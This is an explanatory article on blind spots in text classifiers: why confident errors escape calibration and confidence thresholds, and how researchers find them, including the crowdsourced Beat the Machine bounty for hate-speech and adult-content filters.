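# Blind spots of text classifiers and how they are found without labelled error sets

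## What a blind spot is

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as hateful or benign, or spam or legitimate. It also returns a confidence score from 0 to 1. Operators commonly act on answers that score above a chosen confidence threshold and pass the rest to a human reviewer. A blind spot is a whole kind of text for which the classifier returns the wrong class at high confidence. The reviewer never sees these texts, so nobody corrects the errors.

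*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) considers a firm that scores web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can keep their brands away from it. The builders train the filter on the kinds they know about, such as racist and antisemitic pages. Suppose they never thought of hatred of dwarves or of data miners, both of which the paper mentions as real cases. A page of abuse against dwarves may share little vocabulary with the abuse in the training data, so the filter could well pass it as benign with a confidence of 0.97. Passing one such page is an error, but if the filter passes most pages of this sort, it has a blind spot.

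Commercial filters still have gaps like this, at least under a broad definition of hate speech. *HateCheck* (2020) is a suite of test sentences for hate-speech filters, many of them templates with a slot for the group under attack. In *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), Willats, Pennington and colleagues filled the slot with three groups that filters seldom cover: Trump voters, homeless people and furries (a subculture whose members identify with human-like animal characters). They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged texts that are hateful with the share of hateful texts that are flagged. With only the hate category switched on, the F1 of Google's Perspective API fell from 0.851 on the original groups to 0.143 on the new ones. LlamaGuard 3's fell from 0.887 to 0.420, and that of OpenAI's moderation service from 0.996 to 0.923. Perspective classified 29%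 of the new sentences correctly, compared with 23% for a filter that labels everything benign.

Policy explains some of that fall. Most hate-speech rules do not protect people based on how they vote, so a filter that follows such rules is correct to let the sentence through. Willats and colleagues also tested their own product, and they added the three groups to its written policy but did not change the rival filters. The figures therefore show a describable kind of text that two of the filters mostly miss. Whether each miss is an error depends on who sets the true label, and every definition of a blind spot takes that label as given.

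### Confident errors and doubtful ones

Let *y* be the true class of a text, *ŷ* the class that the classifier predicts and *c* its confidence. Chen (2024), in *Blind Spot Illumination in LLMs through Data Valuation and Synthetic Sample Generation*, a master's thesis at Delft, calls the prediction an unknown unknown when

*ŷ* ≠ *y* and *c* ≥ *τ*,

where *τ* is the confidence threshold. With two classes, the classifier gives each a probability, the probabilities add up to 1, and *c* is the larger of them. It can never drop below 0.5. Chen sets *τ* at 0.65, as several earlier studies did, which is a fairly low bar, and *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) raises the objection that a fixed threshold counts errors which the confidence score already predicts.

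A wrong prediction with *c* below *τ* is a known unknown. If the filter passes the page about dwarves with a score of 0.55, a reviewer would probably catch the mistake, but at 0.97 it is an unknown unknown. Both names come from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld that Attenberg and colleagues quote at the start of their paper. The names are a little misleading, because the ignorance is that of the people who rely on the score.

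In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) find no standard term in the literature for a group of inputs with some meaning in common on which a system errs far more often than it does overall. They use "blind spots" and "unknown unknowns" interchangeably. In *Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization*, Chung, Haas and colleagues (2018) define an unknown unknown as any example in the test data that is missing from the training data. If *S* is the training set and *T* the test set, the set of unknown unknowns is *U* = *T* − *S*, which can include texts the classifier gets right. *U* will usually contain something even when both sets come from the same source, because training data are finite. Studies that search for a classifier's errors mostly keep to Chen's sense, in which an unknown unknown is a single confident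 error and a blind spot is a cluster of them.

### Regions, slices and shapes

A classifier works on features of a text, which may be its words or a long list of numbers that a language model computes from it. These features place each text at a point in a feature space, where similar texts lie near one another. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) assume that confident errors with a systematic cause cluster in this space, and the crowd experiment by Attenberg and colleagues gives some evidence for this. A blind spot is a region where such errors are concentrated. Nobody has fixed how dense the errors must be or how far the region may extend, and Chen concedes that the definition is informal.

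A region in a space of several hundred dimensions is not much use to a person who wants to know what is wrong, so researchers also look for slices. A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a property that someone can describe, such as sarcastic film reviews, messages under ten words, or sentences about women. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, define a blind spot directly as a slice. It is a coherent set of images *Ψ* within a labelled dataset *D* on which the classifier *f* does much worse than on the rest:

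*p*(*f*, *Ψ*) ≪ *p*(*f*, *D* ∖ *Ψ*),

where *p* is some measure of performance. Confidence does not appear in the formula, so a slice on which the classifier is wrong and doubtful counts as well.

The warning that a set of errors is not necessarily a blind spot also applies to text. A random set of misclassified items has an error rate of 100% but may have nothing in common. Even a group of similar errors can be misleading. If a classifier gets 90% of pictures of zebras with people right, a method that groups the other 10% returns a coherent set of zebra pictures, all misclassified. A reader could then conclude that the classifier cannot handle zebras with people, when it mostly can. Identifying a blind spot therefore also requires looking at similar items that the classifier gets right.

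Chen draws two kinds of blind spot on a two-dimensional map of the feature space. A decision boundary divides the space into classes, and in this simplified picture the classifier's confidence grows with distance from the boundary. The first kind is a pocket of texts from one class surrounded by texts from another, so the classifier gives them their neighbours' label. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) illustrates this case with low-confidence errors along the boundary and high-confidence errors in two clusters deep inside the positive region. The second kind is an area with no training data. The classifier must assign every input a class, so the boundary extends through this area too, and a text far from the boundary gets a high score even though nothing like it occurred in training. A benign post that quotes abuse to condemn it is probably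 in a pocket surrounded by real abuse, while a post expressing hatred of dwarves in unfamiliar vocabulary is closer to the area without training data.

### Causes

The usual illustration, from Lakkaraju and colleagues, is an image classifier that has to tell cats from dogs. All the dogs in its training pictures are black, and the cats are white or brown. Nose shape and whiskers would separate the animals, but colour also separates them perfectly in these data, so the classifier may end up using colour alone. If it does, it will repeatedly label white dogs as cats with high confidence.

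The sample was biased because it had no white dogs, so colour, which has little to do with the question, predicted the label in the training data and nowhere else. In text, single words can mislead a classifier in the same way. *HateCheck* found that two commercial filters, and research models near the best of their day, were oversensitive to particular keywords. They did badly on reclaimed slurs, replies that oppose hate speech, and negated hate, all of which contain alarming words without being hateful. This is probably because such words appear in training data mostly in abusive text. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with swearing. Some of the texts that language models wrote for its test contained profanity without being explicitly hateful, and a detector may mistake such language for hate speech.

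Only some gaps in the training data do this kind of harm. Chung and colleagues call a missing example benign if it is missing by chance, and malignant if the collection method excluded it. Collecting more data in the same way fills only the benign gaps. Their example of malignant gaps comes from the US census, which has trouble reaching undocumented immigrants, homeless people and people who speak little English, among others.

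Conditions can also change after training. In distribution shift, the classifier meets a different mix of texts from the one it was trained on. Chung and colleagues study the form in which the frequency of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Lakkaraju and colleagues allow for a subtler change, in the task itself. If a platform extends its hate-speech rules to cover furries, sentences that the filter used to pass correctly become errors, even though the sentences are the same.

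Some classifiers make errors because they are too simple for the task. *A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (Meek, 2016) gives the textbook example of a linear classifier that has to learn "exclusive or" (one or the other, never both). Negation causes the same problem in text. Suppose a classifier adds up one weight per word and calls a review favourable when the sum is positive. It needs a negative weight for "not" to get both "good" and "not good" right, but a positive one to get both "bad" and "not bad" right. No set of weights handles all four phrases, however many reviews are used for training. Meek calls this a representation error, and calls a mistake a boundary error if it disappears once the text is added to the training set with its correct label. The white dog is probably a boundary error, because the classifier can already use nose shape and whiskers.

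Large language models are hardly too simple in this sense, yet they also miss some abuse systematically. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) compares how such models classify hateful sentences that differ only in their target. The models miss abuse about women that they catch when it is about trans people. Their explanations also change. For example, they treat "women like you" as a remark about one individual, but the same phrase about trans people as an attack on a group. This contrast appears in 22 of the 30 templates with missed abuse for Hy4, and in 9 of 16 for DeepSeek. MiniMax missed only two. A model that handles one version of a sentence evidently has the capacity to handle the other, so the cause is most likely what it learned about how people talk about each group.

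### Errors that are not blind spots

Most classifiers also make scattered mistakes. Cabrera and colleagues describe developers who sift through thousands of failures, many of them random and one-off, to find the few that form a pattern. The natural way to check whether a mistake is part of a pattern is to try similar texts. If a classifier mislabels one sarcastic review and gets the next thirty sarcastic reviews right, it has no blind spot for sarcasm.

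Label noise is harder to rule out. Sometimes the classifier is right and the recorded label is wrong, and sometimes the classifier has learned the mistake from wrong labels in its training data. Meek shows why no program can, in general, determine whether label noise is the cause. When the classifier cannot tell apart two training texts with opposite labels, one label may be wrong, or both may be correct and the classifier may lack the feature that would separate the texts. The data look the same in either case, so a person has to read the texts.

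An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered slightly to change the classifier's answer. In Chen's example, a classifier labels "This film has a special place in my heart" positive with 80% confidence. After an automatic attack swaps a few letters in "special", "place" and "heart", it labels the sentence negative with 70% confidence. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, count such a case as an unknown unknown if the alteration also leaves the true label unchanged. They read 100 of their altered texts and found none whose true label had changed. A single garbled sentence is only one point in the feature space, but if the classifier mislabels garbled reviews in general, it has a blind spot for misspelling. Lippmann and colleagues use altered texts as clues from which to guess such wider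 patterns.

### How many labels a search needs

The prediction *ŷ* and the confidence *c* are easy to obtain for any text. The true label *y* is much harder to obtain, and methods for finding blind spots differ considerably in how many true labels they require.

Some methods for finding blind spots need no labels beyond those used to train the classifier. Chung and colleagues, for instance, merge several overlapping data sources and count how often each item recurs. If many items appear only once, many others are probably missing from the data. This estimate indicates where training data are thin, but it cannot confirm that the classifier is wrong about any particular text.

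Other methods request labels one at a time from an oracle, usually a paid person, who supplies the true label of a text. Lakkaraju and colleagues, and Bansal and Weld, limit the search to a fixed number of requests and use each answer to help choose the next text. This suits a customer who rents a classifier over the web and has many unlabelled texts but no access to the training data.

The most demanding methods start from an ordinary labelled validation set, a collection of texts with known classes that the builders kept out of training. Comparing *y* with *ŷ* identifies the errors. Lippmann and colleagues find their first unknown unknowns this way, and the method that Plumb and colleagues propose for images also needs labelled data. But the errors aren't labelled by type, so the task is to discover groups among them, such as forty that involve sarcasm and twelve that involve a reclaimed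 slur. Plumb and colleagues avoid relying on type labels because someone would have to foresee the relevant kinds of error before collecting the labels. A validation set is also limited if the builders gathered it in the same way as the training data, because it then has no white dogs either.

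## Why confident errors are hard to detect

A classifier's confidence score often doesn't drop on kinds of text it cannot handle, because the classifier computes the score from the same learned features as its answer. A feature that leads to a wrong answer can therefore also keep the score high.

### One sum for the answer and the confidence

Suppose a company trains a small sentiment classifier on reviews of electronics. Like the classifier that got "not bad" wrong, it adds up a learned weight for every word and labels the review favourable if the sum is positive. "Light" has a weight of +1.2 and "easy" +1.5, because buyers like light laptops and easy set-up. "Nothing" has −0.3, and the other words used below have zero. The company then runs the classifier on book reviews, one of which reads "a light, easy read with nothing in it".

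The raw score is 1.2 + 1.5 − 0.3 = 2.4. A logistic classifier turns a raw score *z* into the probability that the review is favourable with the formula

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ),

which gives about 0.92 here. The reviewer disliked the book, so the prediction is an unknown unknown. The sign of the sum determines the class and its size determines the confidence, and there is no separate calculation to check either of them. Nor does the sum include any measure of how unfamiliar the text is. "Read" may hardly occur in electronics reviews, but a word with zero weight leaves the confidence where it was. More of the misleading vocabulary makes things worse: "a light, light, easy read with nothing in it" has a raw score of 3.6 and a confidence of 0.97.

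A neural language model has far richer features, but its last step is much the same. It computes one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model predicts the class with the highest score, and that class's probability is the confidence. If the model's features do not separate "light" as praise for a laptop from "light" as a complaint about a novel, the confidence cannot separate them either. The white dog that Lakkaraju and colleagues describe gets a high score as a cat for the same reason.

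### Calibration is an average

An operator can still measure how often predictions at a given confidence turn out to be right. A classifier is calibrated if its predictions at 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write this as

Pr(*ŷ* = *y* | *c* = *t*) = *t* for every *t* from 0 to 1.

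The usual measure of how far a classifier falls short is the expected calibration error. The operator sorts *N* labelled predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the differences, with more weight for fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of predictions in bin *b*. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy are ten percentage points apart on average.

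A classifier can be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident in one region. Suppose it makes every prediction with 0.95 confidence. Of 10,000 texts, 200 lie in a blind spot where it gets 30% right, and it gets 96.3% of the other 9,800 right. Overall accuracy is then 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.963, or about 95%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore almost zero, even though confidence exceeds accuracy by 65 percentage points inside the blind spot. Those 200 texts produce 140 of the roughly 500 errors, but they can't be identified from the calibration figures.

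Even perfect calibration at 0.95 implies that one prediction in twenty is wrong, so a few confident errors are no evidence of a blind spot by themselves. (The standardized discovery ratio, a way of scoring searches, allows for this by dividing the errors found by the number that the scores predict.)

Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires confidence to match accuracy within many subgroups as well as overall. Rabanser and Papernot connect it to a practical test that trains a second model to predict which of the classifier's answers are right. If the second model predicts this better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence leaves out information that would help identify errors. This test could well expose the trouble with book reviews, but only if somebody had already labelled some book reviews to train the second model.

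### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling is the most widely used remedy for overconfidence. It divides every raw score by a single number *T* before computing probabilities. The operator chooses *T* using labelled validation data. A *T* above 1 lowers the confidence of all predictions. With *T* = 2, the book review's raw score falls from 2.4 to 1.2, and its confidence falls from 0.92 to 0.77.

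An electronics review that reads "light and easy to set up, nothing to complain about" also has a raw score of 2.4, and the classifier is right about it. Temperature scaling moves its confidence to 0.77 as well. To push the book review below a confidence threshold of 0.65, *T* has to be almost 4, which also pushes down the electronics review and every other correct favourable prediction that scored 2.4 or less. With two classes, dividing by *T* never changes the order of the predictions by confidence, so a human reviewer who starts with the least confident would read the same texts in the same order as before.

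With three or more classes, dividing the raw scores by *T* can slightly change how texts rank by confidence. Suppose one news article has raw scores of 2, 0 and −10 for three topics, and another has 2.8, 0 and 0. The first has a confidence of 0.88 and the second 0.89. After division by 2, the confidences are 0.73 and 0.67, so the first article now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot report that such changes bring small gains in practice. But two texts with identical sets of raw scores stay tied at any *T*.

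Temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error of three image classifiers of different sizes, but it hardly narrowed the gap between each classifier and an ideal one that ranks all its right answers above all its wrong ones. Averaging five separately trained networks, which draws on disagreement between models, narrowed the gap most. Most of the experiments used images, but the argument about ranking applies equally to text.

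### The arithmetic of rare errors

If the scores do not point to the errors, somebody could look for them by reading a random sample of texts. Attenberg and colleagues work out how much reading this would take for hate speech. In other fields, errors often come to light without a search, as when a customer complains to a bank about fraud it missed, but a firm that passes a hateful page as benign usually never finds out.

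Suppose that 0.1% of web pages are hateful and that the filter misclassifies 5% of each class. Among 20,000 pages, it misses one of the 20 hateful pages and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 19,980 benign ones. A reviewer who skips the flagged pages avoids the false alarms but still has to read about 19,000 pages to find the one miss.

Identifying a kind of error also takes more than one miss. Suppose hatred of dwarves makes up 1% of hateful pages and the filter misses all of it. Such a page then turns up once in 100,000, so finding ten, which may be enough to suggest a pattern, means reading about a million pages.

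People who label pages also make mistakes. If a labeler wrongly marks 1% of benign pages as hateful, the 19,000 passed pages yield about 190 false discoveries alongside the one real miss. Attenberg and colleagues note that a page often needs more than one label for this reason, which multiplies the cost.

Bad labels also distort measurements of confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of factual questions in which the automatic scoring treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers. Correcting cases like this raised the measured accuracy of a DeepSeek model by four points and a Sonnet model by three, and made both models look substantially better calibrated.

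### Sampling where the classifier is unsure

Reading texts at random wastes so much effort that practitioners often label the texts on which the classifier is least confident instead. This method, called uncertainty sampling, is a form of active learning, which trains a classifier in rounds and adds labels in each round for the texts expected to improve it most.

Uncertainty sampling is sensible for training, because near misses show where the decision boundary should run. It also finds many errors, since doubtful predictions are often wrong, but nearly all of these errors are known unknowns. In a pool of book reviews, it would first select reviews with a raw score near zero for labelling, and "a light, easy read", with a score of 2.4, would be far down the list. A label for one of the doubtful reviews might correct the weight of "light", but only by chance. Attenberg and colleagues point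 out that such methods avoid the cases on which the classifier is certain, or at least give them less weight, and so reduce the chance of finding an unknown unknown.

Uncertainty sampling does not always improve training. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds. None of the four methods they tested for choosing comments, two based on uncertainty and two on variety, was reliably better than choosing at random. A language model had already filtered the pool for comments about immigration, which probably left less room to improve on random choice. The comparison also measured overall performance and did not directly test for confident errors.

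### What unlabelled texts cannot settle

In general, no calculation on unlabelled texts and their scores can detect confident errors. Suppose the electronics classifier classifies 1,000 book reviews as favourable, all with a score of 0.92. If 920 of them are favourable, the classifier is calibrated, but if only 300 are, it has a large blind spot. The texts and scores are the same in both cases, so any calculation that uses only them gives the same result.

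Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that nobody can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new texts without assumptions about how the distribution has shifted. This holds even for someone with complete knowledge of the original distribution, including its labels, and of the new texts without labels. The assumptions must determine how likely each label is for each new text. Anyone who knew those probabilities could use them to build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

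Two assumptions about how the data changes are common. Under covariate shift, which Chung and colleagues study, the mix of texts changes but the chance that a given text is favourable does not. Under label shift, the share of favourable reviews changes, but the mix of texts within the favourable and unfavourable groups stays the same. Garg and colleagues use two overlapping bell curves to show that the same data can give different error rates under the two assumptions.

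An example with words shows the same point. Suppose half of the electronics reviews are favourable, "light" occurs in 60% of the favourable ones and 10% of the others, and a simple classifier calls a review favourable whenever it contains "light". The classifier is right 75% of the time. "Light" occurs in 35% of the original reviews but in 50% of a new, unlabelled batch.

- Under covariate shift, reviews with "light" are still favourable 86% of the time and reviews without it are still unfavourable 69% of the time, so accuracy on the new batch is about 77%.
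- Under label shift, the rise means that 80% of the new reviews are favourable. The classifier gets 60% of those and 90% of the rest right, so accuracy is 66%.

Both accounts fit the unlabelled batch equally well. In any case, blind spots may violate both assumptions. Covariate shift requires that every kind of text in the new batch could also have occurred in the original data, and abuse of dwarves that uses unfamiliar words may not meet this requirement. In the book reviews, the link between words and labels has changed.

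Confidence can still help estimate error rates. Garg and colleagues use labelled data from the original source to choose a confidence threshold, set so that the share of predictions below it equals the error rate on that data. The share of new predictions below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate on the new data. Across several image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the method depends on errors continuing to receive low confidence. If the threshold were below 0.92, a batch of misclassified book reviews with confidence 0.92 would count as correct. The method also can't identify which predictions are wrong, since it only estimates how many errors there are.

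### Measurements on current language models

How bad the problem is depends on the classifier and the texts. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) reports that simple neural networks of the early 2000s were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks, but that Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the leading networks of the day were poorly calibrated. It also reports that the language models BERT and RoBERTa were less miscalibrated in later tests, but still imperfect.

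Recent studies often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation of right from wrong predictions.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested five open language models on seven tasks. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. On AG News, which sorts news articles into four topics, accuracy ranged from 78% to 86%. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, ranged from 0.68 to 0.81. Qwen3 4B, one of the smaller models, had an AUROC of 0.75, so the wrong answer had the higher confidence in about a quarter of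 such pairs. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.13.

Xie and colleagues then trained this model further on labelled examples of the same tasks. On AG News, its AUROC rose to 0.84 and its ECE fell to 0.02. Training it by reinforcement learning on the same data left AUROC at 0.70 and ECE at 0.11. They argue that reinforcement learning causes overconfidence because it keeps shifting probability towards whichever answer earns more reward, even if the advantage is slight. This explanation is plausible, but the model had already been through reinforcement learning before the experiment. The comparison therefore shows that supervised training can improve the confidence scores, but is weaker evidence about what made them unreliable.

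Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, put labelled examples into the prompt and measured ECE on tasks that included toxicity detection and intent classification. More examples generally made the models more accurate but improved their calibration only slightly. The researchers compared two corrections that use the model's predictions on the examples in the prompt. One fits a single temperature. The other, their own CalibFormer, is a small network trained on other models and tasks to predict whether an answer is right. The table gives the average ECE in percentage points with randomly chosen examples.

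| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (four of the eight tasks) | 12.2 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Temperature scaling removes much of the average calibration error, though it sometimes makes a well-calibrated model slightly worse. Expected calibration error (ECE) is averaged over a whole task, so a model with an ECE of 5 points can still be confidently wrong in a small region of inputs.

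Asking a model to state its confidence in writing can work much worse. In *Beveridge*, a company's paper about its own product, Jothi (2026) had five general language models answer questions about business documents and give a probability for each option. The best was right 91.1% of the time, but none of the five had a confidence threshold above which its answers were 95% accurate. The company's much smaller calibrated model could handle 76% of the decisions at that accuracy. The test treats answers with the same stated confidence as one group, so a model that states 0.99 for nearly everything cannot pass. The company also generated the test documents and switched off or limited the general models' reasoning, so the figures are best read as a warning about stated confidence in this set-up.

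Models built to return a probability for every option can make fairly few confident errors. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six of them on 1,273 questions, a task close to text classification. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.90, the best model, JEV 1.13, got 15 of 877 wrong (1.7%), while Solar Decide got 110 of 1,017 wrong (10.8%). A model can also be poor at ranking its answers overall and still be fairly reliable above a high threshold. Kev 4B had the lowest AUROC, 0.78, but only 3% of its confident answers were wrong, because it gave so few of them (199).

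The source of a fine-tuned classifier's training labels may affect how many of its errors are confident. Hakimi and colleagues tested classifiers on about 1,000 human-labelled comments. When the training labels also came from people, 2–14% of the errors had a confidence above 0.90, depending on the underlying model. The figure was 11–30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21–39% with labels from Qwen3.5, even where the classifier made fewer errors in total. A moderation team that reviews only low-confidence cases would therefore see a smaller share of the errors. However, the training sets had 3,800 labels from people and almost 25,000 from each language model, so their size may explain part of the difference.

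Some of these errors persisted after retraining. One comment combines a line about taking people as they are, the word *Leitkultur* (a loaded German term for a dominant national culture) and an emoji that signals sarcasm. The sarcasm could be aimed at the line or at *Leitkultur*. The classifiers trained on the three kinds of labels all chose the same reading, with confidences of 0.88, 0.94 and 0.92, but the human majority chose the other. Hakimi and colleagues attribute such cases to real ambiguity.

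The worst figures come from fine-tuned models tested on unfamiliar topics. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a widely used collection of real and fake news. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, reached an F1 of 0.9993 when the test articles were a random sample. When the test topics were missing from the training data, its F1 was 0.9995 on the validation articles but 0.26 on the test articles. A simple linear model ranked the unfamiliar articles better.

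In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell human writing from machine writing. They trained it on nine kinds of text, such as news summaries and restaurant reviews, and tested it on a tenth. They repeated this with each kind held out in turn and pooled the results, which covered 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts. The detector was at least 95% confident in 99.4% of its predictions, but only 69% of these were right. It labelled 3,019 of the human texts (60%) as machine-written with near certainty, and these made up almost all of its confident errors.

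The detector's average AUROC for separating machine texts from human ones was still 0.93, but AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the texts. If every human text scored 0.96 and every machine text 0.99, the ranking would be perfect, but a threshold of 0.95 would flag every human text. When the threshold was set to flag only 1% of human texts, the detector caught 59% of machine texts on average, compared with 80% when it had trained on all ten kinds.

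Shen and colleagues raised this figure from 59% to 69% by adapting the detector to each new kind of text and combining the adapted version with the original. The adaptation needed only ten labelled examples per class, but they had to come from the new kind of text, so someone must first know which kind to collect.

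## Paying people to find errors

People often know of kinds of text that a classifier's builders never thought to collect, and a company can pay them for examples. Attenberg and colleagues did this with a system they called Beat the Machine. It offered workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, a bounty for every web page that a classifier got wrong. They compare this to hiring "white hat" hackers to break into a company's own systems. The workers looked for errors in two classifiers meant to protect advertisers, one that detected hate speech and another that detected adult content.

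The search needs no labelled validation set or collection of known errors, but a trusted person has to label every page a worker submits. The worker's label is unreliable because the worker has money at stake, and the classifier's label can't be used because a successful submission is one it gets wrong. Chen lists the need for this second group of people as a limit of the method.

### How the bounty changed

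In the first of several designs, workers sent in the addresses of pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They received 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents more for each error. Trusted judges labelled the pages, and the system compared their labels with the classifier's. Student interns judged the pages in the experiments. In the live system, the judges came from a different marketplace, oDesk, and received training, which made it harder for workers to game the task.

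Workers waited from a few minutes to a few hours for a verdict, and until then they could not tell whether they were good at the task. The next version therefore ran the classifier as soon as a worker entered a web address, showed the result and asked whether it was correct. A worker who disagreed could submit the page for provisional points, which were converted to cash once a judge confirmed the error.

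This gave workers something to learn from, but they mostly sent benign pages that the filter flagged as hateful. The researchers mainly wanted hateful pages that it passed as benign, which are far harder to find. Because hate is so rare, nearly every page the filter flags is a false alarm, so a worker who disputed every flag would usually be right. Some workers also cheated by entering random addresses and disputing whatever the filter returned.

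Attenberg and colleagues then split the job into two tasks, one for hateful pages that the classifier missed and one for benign pages that it flagged. In the first task, the system could immediately reject any page that the classifier clearly flagged, so people could no longer earn money by disputing every decision.

The last change was to increase the bonus with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, since a flat payment gives workers no reason to prefer high-confidence errors to low-confidence ones. An error at full confidence earned 1,000 points, worth 50 cents. Workers could also earn a small bonus when the classifier was right but unsure, for example if it rated a hateful page as only 60% likely to be hateful.

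Both payments fit a single rule, in which the bonus depends on the gap between the classifier's score and the truth. If *s* is the score for hate and the page really is hateful, the bonus in cents would be

50 × (1 − *s*).

A hateful page scoring 0 earns the full 50 cents. If the payment falls linearly as the score rises, a hateful page scoring 0.25, which the filter passes with a confidence of 0.75, earns 37.5 cents, and one scoring 0.60 earns 20 cents. The paper gives only the maximum, so the real scale may have been steeper.

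There is a good argument for a steeper bonus scale. On a straight scale, an error at a confidence of 0.51 still earns about half the top bonus, so workers who can find low-confidence errors more than twice as fast as high-confidence ones earn more by looking only for the low-confidence ones. The scheme also pays as much for the tenth page of one kind as for the first, so workers who find a weak spot have an incentive to keep exploiting it. This may suit a company that wants to measure the size of a blind spot, but not one that wants to find out how many blind spots its classifier has.

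### What the workers found

Attenberg and colleagues compared the bounty with a standard quality check, which divides the range of confidence scores into equal bins and draws the same number of pages at random from each. This stratified sample contains a larger share of uncertain predictions than ordinary traffic, so it usually finds more errors than a plain random sample.

| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among workers' submissions |
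|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |

For hate speech, a judge therefore had to label about four submitted pages to confirm one error, compared with eleven pages from the stratified sample. The errors that workers found were also more serious. In a quarter of them, the classifier had classified an objectionable page as benign with 100% confidence, while most of the errors in the stratified sample were near misses.

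The bounty was also cheap. A hundred hate-speech submissions with 27 errors would cost at most $13.70 in basic pay and error bonuses, or about 50 cents per error. This excludes the judges' wages and the small bonuses for doubtful predictions.

However, the two error rates measure different things. The sampled pages were simply drawn, whereas workers chose each page they submitted after seeing the classifier's answer and may have discarded dozens of others first. The comparison counts the judges' work but leaves out the time workers spent searching, which the company did not pay for by the hour. Since workers could see the classifier's answer before submitting, 27% is a little low. In the other cases, they had presumably misjudged the page, gambled on the judge's verdict, or settled for a smaller payment.

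### Whether the errors belong together

Attenberg and colleagues tested whether the confident errors that workers had found had anything in common. They trained a new model on some of these errors to separate missed pages from false alarms, then tested it on the rest. The new model did well, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. A model trained and tested on pages from the stratified sample did worse, and each model did poorly on the other's pages. The researchers concluded that workers had found whole areas that the classifier got systematically wrong, whereas sampling had found ambiguous cases that were hard to learn from.

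Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, cite this result from the work on Beat the Machine as evidence that unknown unknowns cluster in particular regions of the feature space, and so does Chen. The result is weaker evidence than these citations suggest, because it could have arisen in at least two other ways.

One possible explanation comes from the test itself. Every page in it is an error, so its true class is always the opposite of the one the old classifier chose. A new model can therefore do well by learning which cues the old classifier responds to and giving the reverse answer. Suppose the old classifier flags pages that contain slurs and passes all others. Among its errors, every page with a slur is then benign and every page without one is hateful. A new model could sort them perfectly with that single cue, however varied the pages were otherwise. This should work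 best where the cues are strong and the old classifier is most confident, and worst near the decision boundary. It would explain the better score on the workers' errors. It explains the poor transfer less well, since reversed cues should also help a little with the sampled errors.

The workers' search habits are another possible explanation. People looking for missed hate might go to a few extremist forums, while people looking for false alarms might look up pages on the history of racism, so the two sets of pages would differ in subject. Workers who found a page that paid would also tend to look for more like it. If a worker's pages are split between the training and test portions, a model can score well by learning to recognise that worker's favourite sources.

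The usual safeguard is to keep all the texts from some workers out of training. In a later project, *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) did this with texts that annotators wrote to fool a hate-speech classifier. Their model did well when the same annotators had contributed to the training and test data, but substantially worse on texts from annotators left out of training. Attenberg and colleagues report no such test for Beat the Machine, so some of the coherence they measured may well have come from the workers.

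A judge confirmed each error, but the test does not show how often the classifier gets similar pages right.

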